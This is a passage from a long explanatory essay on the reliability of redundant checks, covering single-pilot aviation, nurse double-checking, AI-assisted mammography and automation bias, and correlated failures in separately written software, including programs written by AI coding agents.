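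Pilots in an Airbus A350 simulator faced system failures and a medical emergency in the cabin. A complex failure could put a heavy workload on the lone pilot, though crews varied a great deal. Pilots who ended the rest period early, before the medical emergency got worse, had an easier time than those who waited. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back. We can't tell from a single case how often this would happen, but catching this type of error is part of a second pilot's job.

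Waking the other pilot also takes time. Earlier research suggests that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The A320 experiment found no such effect on performance, but it had so few crews that it could easily have missed one. Most pilots in the A350 experiment struggled to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency.

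A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because it threatens both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet, a person can then act sensibly for about 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

Machines could replace part of what the second pilot does. A monitoring system would have to detect subtle incapacitation in about 90 seconds, roughly as quickly as a colleague does. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be much too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision.

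The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that the proposal was more dangerous. They could not judge how well the planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them details, and the experiments were too small to measure the risk of an accident. But a regulator that requires equal safety needs evidence for it, and the manufacturers have not yet provided enough.

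The requirements are even stricter for flights with only one pilot on board. Rutten and colleagues point out that the aircraft would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly during take-off or landing, then find an airport and land by itself. Such an aircraft would hardly need a pilot to fly it, and the pilot would mainly be there to make decisions when something unexpected happens. An operator on the ground could help, but only while the radio link worked and nobody interfered with it.

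Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The Air Line Pilots Association, a large North American union, published a paper in 2019 on the dangers of flying with a single pilot. Unions argue that a second pilot shares the work in an emergency and catches errors that automation would not recognise. Many pilots in the EASA survey feared that the workload for one person would become unmanageable. Unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither side's confidence is good evidence without data. However, the EASA study's findings are consistent with the unions' argument about catching errors.

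### Older Citation jets

Some small jets already fly with one pilot. From 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let suitably trained pilots fly alone in certain older Cessna Citation business jets certified for a crew of two. In September 2026, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* announced the end of these exemptions.

Over the 18 years of accidents cited in the notice, older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other Citation models flown by one pilot. Because both groups had a single pilot, the comparison does not show how much a second pilot would help. It suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two pilots than in one that a single pilot can legally fly, but even that is uncertain because the models also differ in age and equipment.

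The FAA also calculated the accident rates per aircraft, not per hour flown. If each older jet flew twice as many hours a year as each of the others, the rates per hour would be equal. If each flew half as many hours as the others, the older jets' rate per hour would be four times as high.

Poor training may explain some of the difference. The FAA found incomplete records, training in unsuitable devices and examiners who had falsified checks. It withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. The notice mentions a crash that killed six people in May 2025, six months after the pilot had received an improper check. Investigators had not yet established the cause of the crash.

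FAA head Bryan Bedford later described the evidence differently. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he said in October that NTSB data showed an accident record more than twice as bad for Citations flown by one pilot under the exemption as for flights with two pilots. That would be a direct comparison of one pilot with two, but the FAA's notice contains a different comparison.

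*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Business Aviation Association and a group of Citation pilots have asked the FAA to release its data. Industry groups say the decision punishes operators who followed the rules along with those who did not. They want the FAA to allow single-pilot flights again if the aircraft has approved modifications and the pilot has extra training. Bedford called the idea interesting and agreed to keep discussing it.

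## Second checks by people and by AI in medicine

In many hospitals, a nurse who prepares a high-risk drug must ask a second nurse to check it before the patient receives it. According to Westbrook (2026) in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, American hospitals took the idea from engineering in the 1960s, and it spread around the world before anyone had tested it on real wards. The second nurse, like the monitoring pilot in a cockpit, knows that someone else has already done the work. Here q is the share of the first nurse's errors that the second nurse misses.

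In an independent double check, the second person works without seeing or hearing the first person's answer. The second nurse reads the prescription, calculates the dose and compares the result with what is in the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, perhaps by saying "five millilitres" while holding up the syringe, and the second nurse confirms it. If the correct dose was half a millilitre, an independent checker would have to make the same tenfold mistake to miss the error, but a primed checker could miss it simply because the syringe holds the amount they expect to see.

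### Double checks on hospital wards

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared each dose with the child's records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 (1 per cent) got one. Another 92.5 per cent got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

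The mandatory checks did not measurably change the error rate. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase. If both groups of doses started with the same error rate, q was close to one.

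A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 416 times. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the doses that one nurse checked alone, which would put q at about 0.8. Nearly all of the difference was in minor errors. Errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm affected 7.5 per cent of the double-checked doses and 6.6 per cent of the others. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a second check, so a check may work better when the first nurse has doubts.

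These comparisons are not randomised. If nurses skip a mandatory check mainly when a dose is simple, the checks could be preventing errors without this appearing in the figures. The observers also counted departures from hospital rules and manufacturers' instructions as errors, and a colleague trained on the same ward may see nothing wrong with them.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, a nurse explained why repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Primed checks also take time. In Sydney they took an average of 6.4 minutes each,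 or 107 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses.

Other studies found more benefit from double checks but are less reliable. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an Australian trial from 1992 in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That implies a q of about 0.7, though the researchers doubted that the difference mattered to patients. The trial relied on charts and incident reports, which miss most errors. This helps to explain why its error rates were hundreds of times lower than those in Sydney, and it makes the trial weak evidence of how many errors a second nurse catches.

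A study that counts only the errors that get through cannot measure q, for the same reason that reviews of airline accidents cannot. For *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues filmed 15 teams of doctors and nurses treating a mannequin. Errors occurred in 52 of 180 drug administrations. In one, a nurse read the dose for another drug on the line above, and the mannequin received 320 mg of an anaesthetic instead of 32 mg. Staff noticed only two of the 52 errors afterwards, but the 52 exclude any mistake that a colleague corrected before it reached the patient.

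Westbrook cites two systematic reviews that found little or no reliable evidence that double checks reduce errors. The later one covered 13 studies, only three of them good quality, and none measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but selectively. The reviews' findings are compatible with this advice because almost all the evidence up to then concerned checks that were not independent.

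### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook's team has since tested independent checks directly. In 41 two-hour simulations with planted errors, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs using both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. With these results, we can compare the pairs' failure rate with the square of a single nurse's failure rate.

| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by a pair | What squaring predicts |
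|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% |

Even with independent checks, pairs of nurses missed twice as many errors as squaring the miss rate for one nurse would predict. Part of the reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to spot an error in a pair than when checking alone. On that figure, the first nurse in a pair missed about 40 per cent of errors instead of 34, and the second missed about 55 per cent of those the first had missed. Some planted errors are also harder to see, so both nurses tend to miss the same ones, just as bad weather can make two machines fail together.

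The less experienced nurses did slightly worse in pairs than alone, though chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, the first nurse must have become less careful when paired, because a second checker who caught nothing would only leave the first nurse's errors in place. With people, unlike engines, the presence of a second channel can raise p, the failure probability of the first.

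Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. A children's intensive care unit in the United States dropped its mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 patients. That is reassuring about ordinary errors, but it is much weaker evidence about a tenfold overdose that might happen once in several years, the kind of error most people have in mind when they defend the double check. Experienced nurses in the trial missed half as many errors when they checked independently, which is a reasonable argument for keeping independent checks for the few drugs where a mistake could kill. But nurses told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

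### More guards and less security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards can make a nuclear plant less secure. The first is a shared cause of failure, such as a traitor in the force. The second is shirking, also called social loafing. The third is overcompensation, when people who feel better protected take greater risks. For instance, managers of a plant with a large guard force might decide that they can safely store more dangerous material there.

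To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the result depends on this assumption by instead multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the probability that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

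| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies it by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, adding a third guard does slight harm, and six guards provide no benefit. Bunn finds this implausible, since many facilities employ far more than six. Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force also lets a facility require two people for any critical task, so that one traitor cannot act alone.

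Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument on a computer. The results supported two of the three mechanisms. Shared causes of failure could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. But the results, like Sagan's own figures, followed from assumed effects, and nobody had measured how strong these effects were among guards.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, think more highly of redundancy. Downer notes that Rochlin and colleagues identified it in 1987 as a key strategy of such organisations and criticised managers who would cut it to save money. On an aircraft carrier, several people watch each landing from different places, and any of them can call it off. Each observer has a separate view and a separate duty, which probably makes it harder to leave the work to someone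 else. A nurse who countersigns a colleague's syringe often has neither. The carrier research has a weakness too, because it looked at successful organisations, and unsuccessful ones may have had just as many people watching.

### AI as a reader of X-rays

In breast screening in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and they discuss the case or consult a third if they disagree. Reading is repetitive work, since only about one screened woman in 200 has a cancer they can find, and many countries are short of radiologists. An AI reader is therefore attractive even if it is only as accurate as a human one.

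*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, so it influenced where the radiologists looked as well as how many of them read each mammogram.

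Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers that doctors found either at screening or before the next screening was due, compared with 73.8 per cent for screening by two radiologists. It raised no more false alarms and, in interim results, cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they include those that readers missed and those that grow fast. The AI group had 82 of these, which is 12 per cent fewer than the 93 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262) but was followed by only 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers probably grew slowly and would have been found at the next screening or never caused harm, so detecting them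 may have improved health less than their number suggests.

The trial is strong evidence that using AI this way is at least as safe as using two radiologists, and takes much less work. It cannot show how often an AI and a radiologist working separately would miss the same cancer, because the radiologists saw what the AI had marked.

### When the AI is wrong

Wrong advice can mislead radiologists, even experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, the moderately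 experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

If the AI is the first channel and the radiologist the second, q in this experiment was between 54 and 80 per cent. The same radiologists erred only about 20 per cent of the time when the advice was good. A good product would give far less bad advice than the experiment did, but its mistakes may be no easier to catch, because people have little reason to look for errors in a system that is nearly always right.

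Software can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers saw the same images without the software and found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that readers took a missing mark as a sign that nothing was there.

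This is consistent with the Swedish trial. Radiologists in the trial may sometimes have trusted the AI too much, but it helped them find more cancers than they may have missed as a result.

### A human who finds 80 per cent and an AI that finds 70

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI can make people much safer. The paper is a reply to Zhou and colleagues, who tested AI models on recognising laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70 per cent. Radpour thinks this is the wrong test, because a hazard goes unnoticed only if the human and the AI both miss it. If a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI spots 70 per cent, the researcher misses 20 per cent, the AI misses 30 per cent of those, and only 6 per cent get past both. For a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only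 half, the AI would cut the share missed from 50 per cent to 15.

The general point is right, and Zhou and colleagues' threshold does not determine whether an AI is useful as a second check. But the figure of 6 per cent requires q to be 30 per cent, meaning that the AI does as well on the hazards the researcher misses as on the others. Radpour expects this because an AI does not get tired or stop noticing a danger after months of routine. That is a good argument about lapses of attention, but it is less convincing for hazards that are hard to recognise, such as a build-up of static electricity, because an AI that learned from human writing may overlook the same things that people do.

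Salim and colleagues (2020), in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms*, ran AI software on old mammograms, so the radiologists had never seen its answers. The first radiologist had found 77.4 per cent of the cancers, and the best program found 81.9 per cent. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have missed 4.1 per cent. They missed 11.4 per cent, because the program also missed half of the cancers that the radiologist had missed. Adding the program still halved the number of missed cancers, but it also led to more false alarms.

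Radpour's own evidence also suggests a q well above 30 per cent. The paper cites research in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent, so 55 per cent of the errors remained. In the laboratory example, a q of 50 per cent would leave 10 per cent of hazards unnoticed instead of 6.

These figures hold only if the person works as carefully as before and acts on the AI's correct warnings. Radpour acknowledges the second condition, and calls uncritical deference to a wrong AI the most dangerous case. The first condition matters just as much. If q is 50 per cent and the researcher, trusting the AI, now spots 60 per cent of hazards instead of 80, the two together miss 20 per cent, as many as the researcher used to miss alone. If q really were 30 per cent, the benefit would disappear only if the researcher spotted no more than about 33 per cent of hazards.

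A hospital or laboratory can keep a person's judgment independent by asking for their answer before showing them the AI's. The person then has to do the whole task, and a wrong suggestion can mislead them only if they change their mind. But this gives up part of the Swedish system's appeal, because its software saved radiologists work by flagging in advance the images that needed the most attention.

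## When separately built software makes the same mistakes

Two copies of a program that receive the same data give the same answer, unlike two nurses, who can read the same prescription and arrive at different doses. Software doesn't wear out as hardware does. It fails because of design errors, which every copy shares, so if one copy is wrong, the other is too, and q is close to one.

### Ariane 5

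On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course less than 40 seconds into its flight and broke up. It carried two identical units that measured its movements. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the same software error shut down both units.

Each unit calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The program came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, and the active unit switched itself off, as its specification required after any such error. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier for the same reason. It then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic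 data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Switching off a unit with a broken chip is sensible because the backup's chip is probably fine. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures of this kind, and on this flight both units switched off even though their hardware was working. Engineers had identified seven values that might overflow but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Nobody ran a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path, which would have exposed the error.

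Suppose a unit's hardware fails on one flight in 10,000 and its software on one in 1,000. A second identical unit cuts the hardware risk to one in 100 million, but the software risk stays at one in 1,000.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a similar failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company. A hidden software fault shut down the main flight-data server, then the backup server, which ran the same program. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

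Copies can still help if they do not receive exactly the same data. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept working in 82 per cent of software failures, giving a q of 18 per cent, because many of the faults appeared only when the machine was in a particular state. Ariane's two units did not get this benefit, because both were measuring the same flight.

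### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters hoped that each version would then not need to be as reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish railways also used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

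A program that fails on a particular input will generally fail on it every time, so the only randomness is in which inputs arrive. The probability that a program gets an input wrong is p, and q depends on how much the inputs that one program gets wrong overlap with those the other gets wrong. Even when separate teams write the two programs, the probability that both fail is p² only if these two sets of inputs overlap no more than chance would predict.

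*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to determine from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and gave 241 yes-or-no results for every set of readings.

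Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. Because each test stood for an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that a million tests represented about 20 years of use.

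Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 tests in a million. But different programs tended to fail on the same tests.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. To estimate how often this would happen if the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate the probability that no version fails on a test and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from 1. This gives about 126 tests in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

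By these counts, two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million, 26 times as often as squaring 0.07 per cent predicts. The value of q was therefore about 2 per cent: when one version failed, the other failed too about that often.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. A majority vote among three versions would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, averaged over every possible trio. A single version would have failed about 19 times as often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test in a million.

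About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student allowed for only one of the two possible angles at the chosen point, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

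Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. The distance between the universities did not prevent such faults either, since the ones they had analysed involved programs from both. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### The dispute over the experiment

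Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students objected that the experiment was a small class project, with a six-page specification, too little testing and none of the strict rules that real N-version development requires. In their own experiment, teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair.

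About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voter cannot help when that happens. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance predicts. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity.

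The most useful evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 versions, because its development method was close to UCLA's and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results were also inconsistent with the versions failing independently. The average version failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and the average trio on 0.02 per cent, a thirtyfold improvement.

Knight and Leveson therefore had the stronger argument about independence. The critics were right that students' programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence of how large q is in professional software. Ashmore and colleagues describe a more relevant test from 1985, in which professional programmers built a naval command system of about 8,000 lines. When part of the program gave an unacceptable result, an alternative version of that part took over. This dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, so 26 per cent got through.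 But the system had to detect each error and restore its earlier state before it could try the alternative, and the experimenters thought that weaknesses in the restoring step had lowered the success rate.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separately written programs could fail together. They considered all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it.

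- A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability p, which is the average of θ over all inputs.
- If two teams work separately, their programs are two independent draws from this population. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)².
- Over all inputs, both therefore fail with a probability equal to the average of θ².

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies. So:

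P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that a tenth of all programs fail on each hard input, and that none fail on the rest. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 10^-4, which is a hundred times the 10^-6 given by squaring p. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so q is 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

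If only 0.5 per cent of inputs were hard, p would halve but q would not change. A second program would still fail on a tenth of the inputs that made the first fail. Engineers have the same problem with the beta factor.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, in which case programs can fail often and still fail independently. Inputs to real software are unlikely to be equally difficult, because most are routine and a few involve awkward cases such as three points in a line. Of the 13 joint failures per million tests in Knight and Leveson's data, p² accounts for only about 0.5, and the variance accounts for the rest.

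Dependence also makes extra versions less useful. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below 10^-9. With the assumed differences in difficulty between inputs, it would take 17 versions.

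Voting can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a single version chosen at random has a 60 per cent chance of failing on it, and a majority vote of three has a 65 per cent chance. As the number of versions grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. With many versions, the system's failure probability therefore cannot fall much below the probability of meeting such an input.

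The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair might have no failures in common, but a buyer who orders two programs cannot know in advance whether their pair will share any.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

If inputs are hard because everyone solves the problem the same way, it makes sense to require different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, which might mean different programming languages or different algorithms. Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty for every input, and the formula becomes:

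P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 per cent of inputs each cause a tenth of the programs written by a given method to fail. If this is true of both methods, p is 0.001 for each, but the hard inputs may differ between them.

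| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with p² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10^-4 | 100 times |
| One in ten | 10^-5 | 10 times |
| One in a hundred, as by chance | 10^-6 | Equal |
| None | 0 | Better than independent |

According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. Mixing two methods that are about equally good should therefore not increase joint failures on average, and may greatly reduce them.

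It is hard to know which row of the table applies, because a manufacturer would need to know how hard each input is for each method, and nobody has that information for a new program. Ashmore and colleagues note that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, regards the degree of difference between two programs as something that usually cannot be measured. It therefore treats diversity as an extra precaution on top of other work. No choice of method helps if the specification itself is wrong, because a program that follows it correctly will be wrong too.

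### Aircraft that use diverse software, and what it costs

Airbus uses diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 airliners. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, wrote that these systems had apparently never had a critical failure where the software was diverse, despite a vast amount of flying. An A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for filtering false sensor readings, but that piece of software had no diverse backup.

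The record looks less perfect since June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic brakes, and the pilots stopped it with the manual brakes about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues class this as a shared software failure. The software had run on more than 8.7 million flights with no other report of the problem.

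Even a perfect record would not show how much diversity contributed, because careful development of a single version might have made the aircraft equally safe. Airbus did not rely on diversity for certification. Littlewood and colleagues report that versions have disagreed in service, but some of those disagreements may have come from brief hardware faults, which two computers running identical software would also have survived.

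Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, though like Airbus it used different types of processor. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software engineers and the engineers who set the requirements, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements. If most dangerous errors are in the requirements, this seems a good decision, because separate teams protect mainly against errors made when turning the requirements into code.

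A second version also costs money that a manufacturer could spend on testing the first. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that a manufacturer should do some basic testing before writing any second version. Their worst program failed on about 1 per cent of inputs and accounted for half of all recorded failures. It had a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests. If they had used 1,200 tests, its chance would have been about one in 100,000.

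Testing finds faults more slowly as a program improves. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Random testing has almost no chance of finding such a fault, but a second, separately built program may handle the same input correctly even if nobody knows the fault exists.

The errors that defeat a voter may be the ones that testers miss. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Test designers may overlook the same awkward cases as the programmers. This may also explain a finding by Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla, who studied more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website in the 2000s. They found that using different languages made programs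 more diverse, but that additional versions brought less benefit as the individual programs became more reliable.

The evidence therefore favours testing one version well before paying for a second, and then using as different a method as possible for the second. A simple backup is often a better choice than a second complex program because it has fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

### Versions written by AI

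Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that cost was a major reason N-version programming stayed rare, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are again asking whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original missile specification to agents from five product families, built on 23 models from several companies, and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test that the students' programs had to pass.

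The agents' programs were individually better than the students' in one respect, because 27 of the 48 never failed in a million tests. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected under independence. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but it counts a test only once however many versions fail on it. The published figures imply that the same 18 versions failed on 419 of the tests. As a result, when one version failed, another picked at random also failed about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the students' programs.

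Most of these programs had the same fault. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with four of the five agent families. Ron and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as one possible source of dependence. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

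Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single version to 131 for three. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence that voting is useful, though much of the gain comes from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single version is 173, and voting lowers it only to about 123. Voting also raised the chance of having no failures from 56 per cent for a single version to 68 per cent for a trio.

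Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages to compare AI-written programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, and programs that could not pass three basic tests. Voting among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell to 27 per cent when the same model wrote all three.

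Changing the model made far more difference than anything else the researchers varied. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and telling a model to find an unconventional solution hardly helped. Stronger models tended to fail on different inputs than other models did, but several programs written by one strong model still failed together. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

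Most of the models in this study were small or already old by 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for the best current models. The study also shows why quality should not be sacrificed for diversity. Trios from a single model were slightly more reliable overall than mixed trios (0.92 against 0.90), although they gained less from voting. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the first tests, so single-model trios contained fewer weak programs.

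Cheap versions may be more valuable for finding errors than for voting on answers. On the 419 tests that exposed the circle mistake, the 48 programs would have split 30 to 18, and a developer who looked into the disagreement could have corrected the fault before anyone used the program. Developers can compare versions without knowing the correct answer, so a computer can run a very large number of tests. But comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every version makes, and a developer who compared only two or three programs could easily have picked ones that all had the same fault.

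## Checkers that watch instead of duplicating

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do. A second program that does the whole job tends to fail on the same inputs as the first, while a program that only checks results can be far simpler, which leaves fewer places for faults.

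### Coverage

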